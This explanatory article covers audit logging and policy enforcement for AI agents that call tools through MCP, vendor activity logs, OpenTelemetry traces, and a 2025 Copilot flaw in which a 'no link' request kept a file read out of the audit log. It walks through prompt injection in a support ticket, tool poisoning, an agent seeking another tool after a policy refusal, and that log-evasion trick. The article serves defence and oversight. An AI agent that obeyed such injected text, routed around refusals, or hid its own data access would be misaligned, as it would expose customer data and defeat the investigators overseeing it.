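# Central logging and policy enforcement for AI agents that use tools, MCP servers and SaaS services

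## How an agent's tool call can be recorded and stopped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools. A tool can be any operation that other software executes on request, such as searching a customer database, running a command on a laptop or sending an email. Companies now connect agents to their tickets, files and customer records. Many of those records are stored in SaaS services, which are business applications, such as Salesforce or Slack, that the supplier runs and customers use over the internet.

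A company that uses AI agents needs an audit log, a record of who did what and when, that is good enough to reconstruct events months later. It also needs policy enforcement, the ability to block an action before it happens. Centralizing both means collecting the records in one place and applying one set of rules to every agent. Otherwise, each agent, tool and service logs and permits whatever its maker chose.

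Governments are still wary of how well this works. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, partly because of concerns about accountability. Agents can produce logs so long and repetitive that investigators struggle to find the useful parts, and the tools they call may run where nobody monitors them.

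### One refund, three tool calls

Suppose a customer support employee tells an agent to settle the refund on ticket 4817. The agent has three tools, one for reading tickets, one for looking up orders in a SaaS customer database, and one for sending email. It has no access to payments, which a colleague in finance releases later.

The agent's software first sends the language model the employee's instruction and a list of tools with a description of each. The model can only produce text, so to read ticket 4817 it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The agent's software carries out the call, adds the ticket's contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model finds an order number in the customer's complaint and produces a second call, to look up order A-1093. The database returns the price, the return date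 and the customer's email address, which the software also adds to the conversation. The model then drafts a message confirming a refund of $84 and produces a third call to send it. Once the mail tool reports success, the model writes to the employee that the customer has been told.

That makes three tool calls and four exchanges with the model. Each exchange repeats everything that came before it, so the last one contains the employee's instruction, the ticket, the order and the email, which is more than any single tool receives.

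### The message, and who handles it

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate programs. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now governs it. The July announcement of the current version reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

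In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* sets out, the lookup of the order is a short message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1093" }
  }
}
```

The method marks the request as a tool call, the name identifies the tool, and the arguments specify what to fetch. The number 7 is used only to match the reply to the request. A real request also includes metadata with the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The reply has the same format and contains the order's details as text and a flag that shows whether the tool failed.

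Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives a fixed role to each of the three components that handle the message. The host is the application the employee uses, for example Claude Desktop. It manages the conversation with the model, obtains the user's consent and enforces any security policy on its side. Each client runs inside the host and connects to exactly one server, which is the program that offers the tools. For the refund, the host would create three clients, one each for the ticket, order and mail servers.

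The protocol is designed to let servers learn as little as possible, so the full conversation stays with the host. This helps privacy but makes auditing harder, because the order server receives a request for order A-1093 without the ticket or the employee's instruction.

It does not name the employee either. A request to a remote server may travel with an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application use another on a user's behalf within stated permissions, and the server can then work out whose authority the agent is using. But the US National Security Agency warned, in NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), that the protocol leaves it to each developer to tie a session to an identity, and that many implementations have no authentication at all. (The NSA wrote this in May, before the July revision, which changed parts of authorization.)

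Servers come in two kinds, which differ in how their traffic can be monitored. A local server runs as a process on the user's machine. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client starts the server, writes messages to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. These messages never cross the company's network. The server can write logs to a separate channel, which the client may capture, forward or ignore.

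A remote server typically serves many clients. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies that each message to the server is an ordinary web request, an HTTP POST to a single address. A company can put its own equipment between the client and the server, and since July the request has repeated a few fields in its HTTP headers so that this equipment can read them easily.

A local MCP server may still contact the internet to do its work. A mail server on an employee's laptop has to send each email through a mail provider. The network carries the connection to the provider, but the MCP message that caused it stays inside the laptop.

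### Four places to watch

Suppose the ticket and order servers are remote and the mail server runs on the employee's laptop. The company can monitor the refund from four places. The first is the agent's own software. The second is a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and the model. The third is a gateway, a proxy in front of the tools that can log, check and refuse tool calls. The fourth is the log that the SaaS service keeps of its own activity. Suppliers also use "gateway" for the proxy in front of the model, and some products do both jobs.

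| Place | Can record | Misses | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The employee's instruction, all three calls and their results, and any approval the employee clicked | What happens inside the services after a call arrives; work by other agents | Yes, all three calls, as long as the software runs the check |
| Proxy in front of the model | The instruction, the tool list, each call the model proposes, and each result that the agent sends back to the model | Whether the agent carried out a call as proposed; anything the agent's code does without the model | Partly. It can withhold the model's answer that contains the email call, but it has no hold on the call itself |
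| Gateway in front of the tools | Tool name, arguments and result for the ticket and the order | The employee's instruction; the email, because its server runs on the laptop | Yes for the ticket and the order, before the tool runs. No for the email |
| The customer database's own log | Which account opened order A-1093, and when, whatever program it used | The instruction, the ticket and the email; often, whether the agent or the employee was using the account | The log cannot. The service can refuse what the account has no permission to do |

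The agent's software has the most complete information about a tool call, but a record or check made there depends on the program that the company wants to control. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients log tool use for audit purposes and that a human be able to deny a call, but it requires neither. As might be expected, the NSA found that many implementations keep no log, or only minimal metadata. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) points out that a safety check inside the agent's own process has no more privilege than the agent itself.

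A proxy in front of the model can record nearly as much of the conversation, because the agent has to send the conversation to the model anyway. However, it records the tool calls the model proposes, not the calls the agent makes. If the agent's software alters an argument before making the call, or the employee rejects the call in a pop-up window, the proxy's log shows only the model's original version until a later exchange reveals what happened, and there is no later exchange if the agent stops straight after its last call.

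Most of the commercial effort goes into the gateway. Red Hat, a software company, describes its own gateway, offered as a technology preview, as a single entry point that gathers the tools of many MCP servers and authenticates whoever calls them. Red Hat says that, combined with its AI platform, the gateway also hides tools from agents without permission to use them and requires approval for sensitive calls. In May 2026 the NSA judged that proxies able to understand MCP, a class that includes these gateways, "remain limited and are still maturing", and it called for caution where sensitive data passes through them.

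Of the places where a tool call can be recorded, the SaaS service's log shows the least about the agent, but it is the only one that records what happened to the data regardless of how the request came in. An employee using a browser, an agent behind the gateway and a thief with a stolen token should all leave an entry, provided that the service logs that kind of access and the customer has turned logging on.

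None of these records is enough to explain the refund by itself, so companies try to combine them, commonly in a SIEM, the system in which a security team collects and searches logs from many sources. Matching the entries is harder than collecting them. To learn why an account opened order A-1093 at 10:42, an investigator has to find the tool call behind that entry, and then the instruction behind the call. Timestamps are enough to match the records of one refund when there is little other activity, but not when two hundred agents share one account. A trace, which is a set of timed records from several systems joined by a shared identifier, solves this problem, but only if every system along the way passes the identifier on.

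### Deciding and enforcing

Suppose the company now moves its mail server behind the gateway, so that all three calls pass through it, and writes a rule that support agents may send email only to the address on the customer's order. Applying this rule takes two components. The policy enforcement point, here the gateway, lets a request through or blocks it. The policy decision point applies the written rules and sends its decision to the enforcement point.

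When the email call reaches the gateway, the gateway holds it and sends the decision point the facts it has: the agent, the employee the agent is acting for, the tool and the recipient. The decision point compares these with the rule and returns a decision, such as to allow the call, refuse it or wait for a person to approve it. The gateway then forwards the call to the mail server or returns an error to the agent. One product can contain both components, but separating them lets one decision point serve many enforcement points. The company can then write the rule once and apply it to the gateway, the model proxy and anything else that can hold a request.

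The email call contains a recipient but not the address on the order, which a different tool returned two steps earlier. A gateway that evaluates each call in isolation therefore cannot apply this rule. It could apply a cruder one, such as a ban on email to addresses outside the company, but that would make the agent useless for refunds.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want central decision points to evaluate each action as it happens. They illustrate the risk of checking permissions only once with an invented support agent much like this one, which triages tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation gives a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up, and the agent relies on stored permissions from then on. An attacker takes over the component, uses the stale permissions to call sensitive account functions, and moves on to the neighbouring agents that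 handle billing and refunds.

An agent may keep trying after a call is refused. MCP lets a server report a failed call in a form the model can read, so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. This helps when a date is in the wrong format, but after a policy refusal it may lead the agent to look for another tool that achieves the same thing. Refused calls therefore belong in the log with the successful ones, and the agencies recommend that staff review them as a priority.

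### When the agent works for someone else

So far everyone in the example has been honest, but anybody can open a ticket. The customer who wrote ticket 4817 could have added a sentence below the complaint, telling the assistant to look up the last fifty orders and include them in its reply for verification.

The model receives the employee's instruction and the ticket in one stream of text. It has learned to tell instructions from other material, but no hard boundary separates them, so it may follow instructions in the ticket. A prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model follows as an instruction. It can be in anything that enters the conversation, including emails, web pages and the results of other tools. It can also be in tool descriptions, which the model has to read to choose a tool. Placing instructions for the model in a tool description is called tool poisoning.

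The customer has no access to the database, but the injected sentence makes the agent use its own access on the customer's behalf. The long-established name for this in computer security is the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a program that has it to use it for them. Access controls do not catch this because the agent is allowed to look up orders and write to customers. The rule about addresses does not catch it either, because the attacker is a real customer with a real order, so the email containing fifty other people's orders goes to the address that the rule allows. A rule that limited the agent to one order per ticket would have stopped it, but someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand.

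An attacker can confuse a deputy with prompt injection or just a plain request. In another of the agencies' invented scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider without special rights asks the agent to apply a patch on all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

A gateway can itself be a confused deputy. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* treats the confused deputy as a problem of MCP proxy servers in particular, and a gateway is such a proxy. It acts for many users, often with credentials that none of them holds.

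### Two tests

Two tests apply to each of the four places, and to every product and incident in the sections that follow.

One is whether all activity passes through the point in question. In the original arrangement, with the mail server on the laptop, the gateway logs the ticket and the order but not the email. Nothing in the log shows that a call is missing, and the missing call is the only one of the three that sent data out of the company. Activity can also bypass a gateway when it comes from a tool built into the agent, a script that contacts the database directly, or an agent that an employee installed without telling anyone. Complete coverage matters more for blocking than for logging, because a record of most calls is still useful to an investigator, whereas an agent may need only one open route to get around a block.

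An investigator must also be able to trust the record, which depends partly on who can change it. The agencies recommend keeping agents in environments from which they cannot write to the logs, and the firewall scenario shows why. Son describes a way to expose changes. Each record in the log includes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the record before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from there on. This does not help with calls that were never recorded.

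An unaltered log can still mislead readers about who was responsible. After the injected refund, the customer database would accurately show the support agent's account opening fifty orders, but it would have no field for the customer who caused it. The agencies make the same point about a procurement agent, whose audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection" because the attacker acts through the agent's trusted identity.

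The text of the ticket would reveal the attack, but whether it survives depends on what is logged. The NSA recommends recording every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, plus, where feasible, a hash of the result. A hash takes up little space and copies no customer data into the log. It can later prove that a given text is the one the agent received, but the text can't be recovered from it. If the attacker has since edited the ticket, the hash won't match the current version, and the investigator can't use it to find out what the agent read. Logging the full text solves that, but the log then contains every complaint, order and address the agents have ever read.

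## Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Enterprise: activity logs supplied by the vendor

A company that buys a ready-made agent doesn't control the agent's software or the servers that run its model. These are two of the four places where someone could record the refund, so the company depends on the vendor for records from both. Anthropic and OpenAI now give business customers fairly detailed records, but most of these weren't available for Anthropic's main agent for office workers until well into 2026.

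### How Cowork got its records

Claude Cowork is an agent that runs in the Claude desktop app or in the cloud. It works on folders the user connects and calls tools through connectors, Anthropic's name for MCP servers added to its products.

In late March 2026, when Cowork was still a research preview, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* listed Cowork activity as missing from audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API, which lets a customer's own software fetch activity records. Conversation history was stored on each user's computer, and administrators could not manage or export it. Anthropic advised customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work. It has since filled much of this gap, so articles from that spring no longer describe the product accurately.

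Even then, Cowork could report some activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending monitoring systems records of what software does. Anthropic warned that this did not replace audit logging. In April, when Cowork became generally available, Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced a fuller set of events. These events cover tool and connector calls, files read or modified, and whether a person or an automatic rule approved each action.

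If the support employee settled the refund in Cowork, the app would normally send one event for the prompt, four for the requests to the model, three for the permission decisions, three for the tool results and one for each model response that contains text. All of them share a value called `prompt.id`, so an investigator can find every event that followed from one instruction. In automatic mode, a classifier decides whether a call may run, and the permission events distinguish calls that the classifier blocked from calls that Cowork denied because the classifier failed or gave no usable answer. This often lets a reviewer tell a suspicious call from a failed check, although a check that fails partway through can also appear as a block.

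By default, however, current versions of the desktop app send only metadata in these events, without the text of prompts, the model's answers or the arguments of tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the names of the MCP server and its tool are sent with those arguments, so they are missing too. A default record of the refund might therefore show three successful calls without showing that one of them sent an email. Administrators can include this content by installing a policy on each device, but the policy doesn't affect sessions that employees start on the web or in the mobile app. The events include the employee's email address and the paths of connected folders whatever the setting.

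Later in 2026, Anthropic extended the Compliance API to Cowork and to Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta that lets Enterprise customers fetch a transcript of each session, with its prompts, answers, tool calls and tool results. Customers on the cheaper Team plan still get only the events.

### Two views of the same session

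When a session runs on the employee's computer, the Cowork app sends the events from the device. Anthropic assembles the transcript on its own servers from the requests that reach its model, as its *Retrieve session transcripts* explains, and installs nothing on the device to do so. The transcript is therefore much like the log that a proxy in front of the model would keep.

It therefore includes the email, which the gateway in the original arrangement missed, and the text of ticket 4817, which arrived as a tool result. If the customer had hidden an instruction in the ticket, an investigator could read it there even after the customer had edited the original. Cowork's events would not show the instruction, since Anthropic lists only details such as size and success for its tool results.

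The transcript is also harder to tamper with. An employee with full control of the laptop could probably stop it from sending events, but could not edit a record on Anthropic's servers. Tool results are a partial exception, because the laptop supplies them. If a malicious mail server sent the message somewhere else but reported success, the transcript would contain the false report.

The transcript leaves out evidence of some attacks. It omits tool definitions and the configuration of MCP servers, so after a tool poisoning attack an investigator would see the model behave strangely without seeing the tool description that caused it. Images and PDFs appear only as placeholders. Tool results are cut off at 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more, up to about a megabyte, so a company exporting with the default setting would lose an instruction that appears after the cutoff in a long document.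 Anthropic masks nothing in the text it does return, so any passwords or customer addresses in that text are readable, and the company has to protect its copies accordingly.

### OpenAI's log files

OpenAI introduced a compliance interface for ChatGPT Enterprise in July 2024 and made it part of a broader Compliance Logs Platform in December 2025. An update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes the platform's output as immutable files, each covering a window of time, with one record per line. A quickstart by OpenAI (2025) shows how the customer's software requests a list of files in one category since a given time, downloads each file, and starts the next request where the last one ended.

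ChatGPT Enterprise's log categories separate activity that Anthropic puts into a single transcript. Elastic, a search and security software company, has documented them for its customers. One category holds the messages in ordinary conversations. Another covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and has fields for the prompt, the tool's input and whether someone approved the call. A third records requests to connected apps and the responses, and a fourth covers custom agents, including their runs, connector calls and use of memory. Other categories cover logins, newly connected apps and administrative changes.

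The app log is the closest match to the refund. In a sample record from Elastic, a user searches a Slack channel through MCP. The record identifies the user, app and conversation, and includes the full search terms and the limit of 20 results. The app's response has a separate record. The app log therefore captures roughly what a gateway would, plus a conversation ID that can be used to find the employee's instruction in the conversation log.

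*Codex Enterprise Compliance* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that the Codex record includes what the developer asked and what Codex answered, but not what the developer did next. Vaughan treats this omission as a design decision. A company that wants to know what happened to the code has to combine the record with its code repository's history.

### Delay and retention

| Record | How the company gets it | Delay | How long the supplier keeps it |
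|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork events | The app or Anthropic's servers send them to the company | Streamed as events occur | The company stores them itself |
| Transcripts of Claude sessions on users' computers | The company fetches them | Typically minutes | Six years by default, or the company's own limit; at most 30 days for customers set up for US health data |
| Transcripts of Cowork sessions in the cloud | The company fetches them | No figure given | No default period |
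| OpenAI compliance logs | The company downloads files | Minutes, according to OpenAI | 30 days |

OpenAI's delay can be longer than the table shows. Cyberhaven, a data security company with a connector for these logs, tells customers that 99 percent of events appear within 30 minutes, so a few can take longer.

The difference in retention matters more. Companies often discover a breach months after it happened, and by then OpenAI's log files are gone unless the customer has saved copies. OpenAI tells customers who want a longer history to download all logs continuously. If the collector that does this fails and nobody notices for five weeks, some logs are lost permanently. Anthropic keeps logs longer by default, which leaves more time to notice such a failure. However, a customer's own retention limit replaces that default, so a short limit chosen for privacy reasons also shortens the period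 the evidence covers. European law has separate rules on how long a company may keep its copies.

Neither of Anthropic's periods covers activity from before the company enabled the Compliance API. Anthropic captures sessions on users' machines only while the API is enabled, so it advises administrators to set up the API before staff get access. The ordinary audit log is no substitute, because its export goes back only 180 days and includes the identifiers of chats but not their titles or contents.

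Fetching records on a schedule can also miss some of them. If the company's software sends an hourly request for sessions active since its previous request, it can miss a session whose last message Anthropic is still processing. Later requests won't return that session either, because they only cover more recent activity. Anthropic recommends that each request cover a period starting a few minutes before the previous request, and that the company remove the resulting duplicates.

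### Spans, traces and a common vocabulary

OpenTelemetry carries Cowork's events and also defines a format for traces, which can connect these records to the customer database's log.

Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start time and an end time. A span also carries attributes, which are named values such as the model the agent used, and two identifiers. One identifies the span that caused it, and the other identifies the trace, the set of all spans from the same request. When one program calls another, it passes on the trace identifier and its current span's identifier so that the second program can attach its spans to the same tree. In MCP, this information can be carried in the tool call's metadata, as Model Context Protocol sets out.

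Programs also have to use the same names, or a search across several agents will miss some of the agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* defines names for model calls, agent steps and, in a related document, MCP requests. A span for a model call is named with the operation and the model, and a span for an MCP request records the method in `mcp.method.name`.

OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions "Development", a status below stable. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the project moved them to their own repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The attribute for the model's supplier, for example, has already changed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to a version history by Greptime (2026), a database company. OpenTelemetry asked existing tools not to switch to the newer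 conventions by default, which avoids breaking dashboards but leaves old and new names both in use. A security team that searches for only one of them will get incomplete results and no error message.

### The refund as a trace

If the agent running the refund and the order server both follow the conventions, the following five spans cover the lookup of order A-1093. All five share one trace identifier, and letters stand in for the long identifiers that real spans have.

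| Span | Caused by | Start and duration | Recorded by | Name | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10:42:01, 19 s | Agent's software | `invoke_agent refund-helper` | `gen_ai.agent.name` = refund-helper |
| B | A | 10:42:05, 2 s | Agent's software | `chat claude-opus-5-5` | `gen_ai.provider.name` = anthropic; `gen_ai.request.model` = claude-opus-5-5 |
| C | A | 10:42:07, 0.6 s | Agent's software | `execute_tool get_order` | `gen_ai.tool.name` = get_order; `gen_ai.tool.call.id` = toolu_58; `mcp.method.name` = tools/call |
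| D | C | 10:42:07, 0.5 s | Order server | `tools/call get_order` | `gen_ai.tool.name` = get_order; `mcp.method.name` = tools/call |
| E | D | 10:42:07, 0.3 s | Order server | `GET` | `http.response.status_code` = 200; `crm.request_id` = req-7731 |

Span A lasts for the whole task. In span B the model proposes the lookup, and in span C the agent carries it out. Spans D and E come from a different program, which could attach them to C only because the agent passed the identifiers along. The company added the last field in E itself. The customer database returns a number for each request it answers, and the order server saves that number.

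The customer database's own log has a line for the same moment:

```
10:42:07  account=support-agent  action=read  record=order/A-1093  request=req-7731
```

An investigator who starts from this line searches the spans for req-7731 and finds span E. Its trace identifier leads to the other four spans, including span C, which contains the tool call toolu_58. Claude's transcripts label each tool call with such an identifier, so the investigator can search the session for toolu_58 and find the ticket the model had read beforehand and the employee's original instruction. The match is exact even if two hundred agents share the support-agent account.

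Each link depends on a different party. The database's supplier has to put the request number in its log, the order server has to save it, and the agent has to pass on the trace identifier. The company must also keep every trace. Many tracing systems store only a sample to save money, which is enough for finding slow requests but doesn't help an investigator if the request in question wasn't sampled.

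Cowork does not yet supply everything this chain needs. Its events include trace and span identifiers only when a beta setting is turned on in what Anthropic calls third-party deployments, where the model comes through another supplier such as a cloud provider. The session transcripts exclude sessions that run on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, so most customers who can get the trace identifiers can't get the transcripts. Claude Code is further along. It has an optional trace export, which Anthropic's *Monitoring* also describes as a beta.

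Without a trace, the investigator must rely on the user account and the time. Transcript times are coarse because each message carries the time of the model request it belonged to. In a sample from Anthropic's documentation, the model proposes a file read at 14:02:11 and the result appears at 14:02:38, so the tool ran at some point in those 27 seconds. On a busy shared account, dozens of other entries could fall within that interval.

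ChatGPT Enterprise offers a different partial link. In Elastic's sample, an opaque session identifier appears in both the request to Slack and OpenAI's app log. If the receiving app keeps that identifier, the company can match the two records and use the conversation identifier to find the prompt. The session identifier doesn't identify a single call, so an investigator would still have to compare times and search terms to find the right request.

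### Blocking needs a separate feature

None of these feeds can stop the email in the refund example, which is sent within seconds of the model's proposal. The transcript takes minutes to appear, and the company's software doesn't retrieve it until its next request. Cowork's events arrive sooner, but the app logs a tool result only after the tool has finished. An alert based on either feed can still help the company suspend an account or warn affected customers, which is useful when an agent is partway through a long series of harmful calls.

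Anthropic sells blocking as a separate feature. *Inference hooks* (2026) announced its beta for Enterprise customers on 5 August. Before the model processes a prompt, Anthropic sends the conversation to a server run by the customer or its security supplier, and waits for that server to allow or deny it. That server is the policy decision point, and Anthropic's is the enforcement point. One configuration covers Cowork, Claude Code and Anthropic's other Enterprise products, with nothing to install on devices.

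In the announced version, the company's server checked prompts and tool results. That would have been too late to stop the refund email, because a mail tool returns its result only after sending the message. Anthropic's current documentation, *Inference hooks*, describes an additional, optional check on tool calls before any of them runs. Because the server receives the conversation, it could compare the email's recipient with the address on the order. A gateway that looks at one call at a time could not apply that rule.

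The check also has weaknesses. If the company's server fails or exceeds the time limit (five seconds by default), Anthropic either blocks the request or lets it through uninspected, depending on which option the company chose. One verdict covers all the tool calls in a response, so the server can't block an email and allow a harmless lookup in the same response. The server doesn't receive tool definitions, and for images it receives only metadata and any text that Anthropic could extract.

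### Agents outside the feeds

The most important exclusion is agents that companies build themselves. If the refund agent were a program the company had written on Anthropic's developer platform, the Compliance API would report administrative events, such as the creation of an access key, and actions on files. It would not include prompts or answers, according to Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026). The ChatGPT Enterprise logs likewise exclude applications built on OpenAI's developer platform, according to Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security software. A company that builds such agents has to produce the spans itself or put a proxy in front of the model.

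Logging also depends on how an employee reaches a covered product. Anthropic records Claude Code when a developer signs in with an Enterprise account on a laptop, but it returns no transcript if the developer uses an access key from the developer platform, goes through Amazon Bedrock, or runs the session in Claude Code's cloud version. Inference hooks, similarly, are not available on Bedrock or Google Cloud. A developer could move outside both controls by changing a few settings, perhaps for an innocent reason such as cost.

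Even within the covered products, a search can miss sessions. Scheduled Cowork tasks in the cloud belong to an agent rather than a person, so they don't appear when a reviewer filters cloud sessions by employee, although the full list usually shows who started each one. If a reviewer requests a particular session on a user's computer and Anthropic has nothing to return, the error is the same whether the session never existed, belongs to another organisation, has passed its retention limit or ran under an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing.

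A reviewer who sees such an error at least knows that something may be missing. A vendor's logging can also fail without an error. In 2025, Microsoft customers found that Copilot had read files without those reads appearing in the audit log.

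## Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025: file access missing from the audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's documents, emails and chats. When an employee asks for a summary of a file, Copilot reads the file and Microsoft adds a record to the company's audit log. According to Microsoft's documentation, the record's `AccessedResources` field should list every file, email or other item that Copilot accessed for the request. In the summer of 2025, an employee could keep a file out of the log by asking Copilot not to link to it.

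### What Korman observed

Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found the problem by accident on 4 July 2025. He was using Copilot to produce audit log entries for a feature that relied on the log, and noticed that the entries were unreliable. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes further tests. An ordinary request for a summary left a record of the file. When Korman asked for a summary without a link, Copilot still gave the summary, but the file did not appear in the log. This worked on any file, including files Copilot had never opened for him, so Copilot was not just reusing text from an earlier, logged read.

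Korman calls the log "empty", whereas Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. If the second account is right, an investigator could have seen that the employee used Copilot at 10:42, but not what Copilot read. Either way, a search for the file would not have found the access.

No other entry in the log filled the gap. The log gets a `FileAccessed` event when a person opens a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage service, but not when Copilot reads one. Korman thinks this is correct, because the user hasn't opened the file directly, but it means the Copilot record has to be complete.

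The flaw could leave file access out of the audit log, but it gave nobody access to new files, since Copilot can read only what the signed-in user is allowed to read. An employee planning to join a competitor could have used Copilot to go through the company's files without the log listing them. The gap could also occur by chance, so companies that must record who accessed sensitive personal data could have had incomplete records even if all their staff were honest.

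### How Microsoft handled the report

Korman reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center. On 7 July the center changed the report's status to "reproducing". By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's published process puts work on a fix at a later stage. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August.

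Korman asked when Microsoft would assign a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw. Microsoft replied that it assigns CVEs when customers need to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. But according to heise online's *AI assistant*, Microsoft had promised a year earlier to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. When Korman objected, Microsoft said it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman, who had not heard of the rating before, accepts that it is consistent with the policy but disagrees with the policy.

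In a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to inform customers either. In the replies Korman quotes, Microsoft explains the lack of a CVE but not this decision, which is harder to defend. The fix could not identify which older records were incomplete. Anyone investigating a leak from that spring would have searched the log without knowing that records of file access could be missing.

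Microsoft may also have had an earlier warning. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, spoke about attacks on Copilot at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists a demonstration by Tamir Ishay Sharbat of "accessing sensitive content without leaving a trace". In *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, Schwartz (2024) reported Bargury's claim that attackers could use Copilot to take data without producing logs, and that Microsoft's security testers knew of the presentations. The demonstration's title doesn't establish that it used the same trick, but Korman later added a note to his post saying that Bargury had found and disclosed the same flaw.

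If so, the flaw was at least a year old, and perhaps nearly as old as Copilot's audit records. Office 365 for IT Pros first wrote about those records in April 2024, according to its article *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (2024). The article also notes that `AccessedResources` was empty for questions about meetings and video transcripts until Microsoft changed this in May.

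A few days after the August 2025 fix, Office 365 for IT Pros tested the kind of prompt that had previously left files out of the audit log, asking Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. This time the audit record included the file, though the test covered only one prompt.

### Why the file may have been missing

Neither Korman nor Microsoft, in its replies to him, identifies a cause, but the way Copilot builds an answer suggests one. Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot's RAG System* explains that Copilot searches an index for relevant documents and adds their text to the prompt before the question reaches the model. Copilot has therefore read the documents before the model starts to write. Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* reports that the model then marks each reference with a number from the list of sources Copilot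 processed, and that it may cite only one of several sources.

Microsoft may have filled `AccessedResources` from the references in the answer. A request for no link would then have left the field empty, which fits what Korman saw. The request might instead have sent Copilot through another part of its software that lacked the logging step. One test would have been to ask a question for which Copilot read several files and cited only one. If the log followed the references, it would have listed only the cited file.

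### Logging the fetch or the answer

Whatever the cause, anyone who builds an agent has to decide whether the software writes the log entry when it fetches data or when it shows the answer. Only an entry written at the fetch records every access. If the log depends on which sources the model cites, anyone who can influence the model can also affect what gets logged.

The difference grows when an agent reads many sources before answering. Suppose a manager asks the support agent why refunds are late, and the agent opens forty tickets but cites three. A log based on the answer lists only those three. If the company later learns that an intruder was using the manager's account, it needs a record of all forty to determine whose data was exposed, because the intruder could have asked a follow-up question about any of them.

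A log based on the answer can also hide an attack. One of the uncited tickets might contain an instruction that changed the answer and told the agent not to mention the ticket. Microsoft describes, in its newer documentation, a flag that marks a resource in which it detected a prompt injection. The flag is part of that resource's entry in `AccessedResources`, so if the resource is missing from the list, the flag is too.

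Logging every fetch makes the log longer and overstates what the person saw, since the manager never read most of the forty tickets. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that a party to a lawsuit could demand every file Copilot accessed for a user, however briefly. Recording each fetch and separately marking the sources that the answer cited can reduce the confusion. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes compliance guidance that also favours recording an event when it happens over reconstructing it after the task is finished.

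Developers can't assume that their tools provide this detail. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, can send activity data to Application Insights, a monitoring service. Sayali-MSFT (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, wrote in June that this data doesn't show an agent's intermediate searches or the sources it discarded. A developer who relied only on this data might never learn about the other thirty-seven tickets.

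### What a hash chain can prove

Someone can also alter a log after the software has written it. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, usually with a hash chain, which Son's design also uses. The software computes each record's hash from the record's contents and the previous record's hash, so a change to either produces a different hash.

Suppose the support agent reads the order it needs, reads a second order unrelated to the ticket, and then sends an email. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters, while a common type of real hash has 64.

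| Record | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:42:07, read order A-1093 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:42:09, read order A-2210 | 7c1e | b94d |
| 3 | 10:42:31, sent email to the customer | b94d | 2fa8 |

If someone changes A-2210 to A-1093 in record 2 to hide the unrelated read, an auditor can detect the change by recomputing that record's hash, which will be, say, e05b instead of the stored b94d. Whoever made the change could also replace the stored hash with e05b, but the auditor would then find that it doesn't match the previous hash in record 3, which is still b94d.

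Now suppose the software never logs the second read. The email becomes record 2, with 7c1e as its previous hash and a new hash of its own. When the auditor recomputes the hashes, they all match because nobody changed the chain, even though the read of A-2210 is missing. For the same reason, hash-chaining Microsoft's audit log would not have exposed the Copilot flaw.

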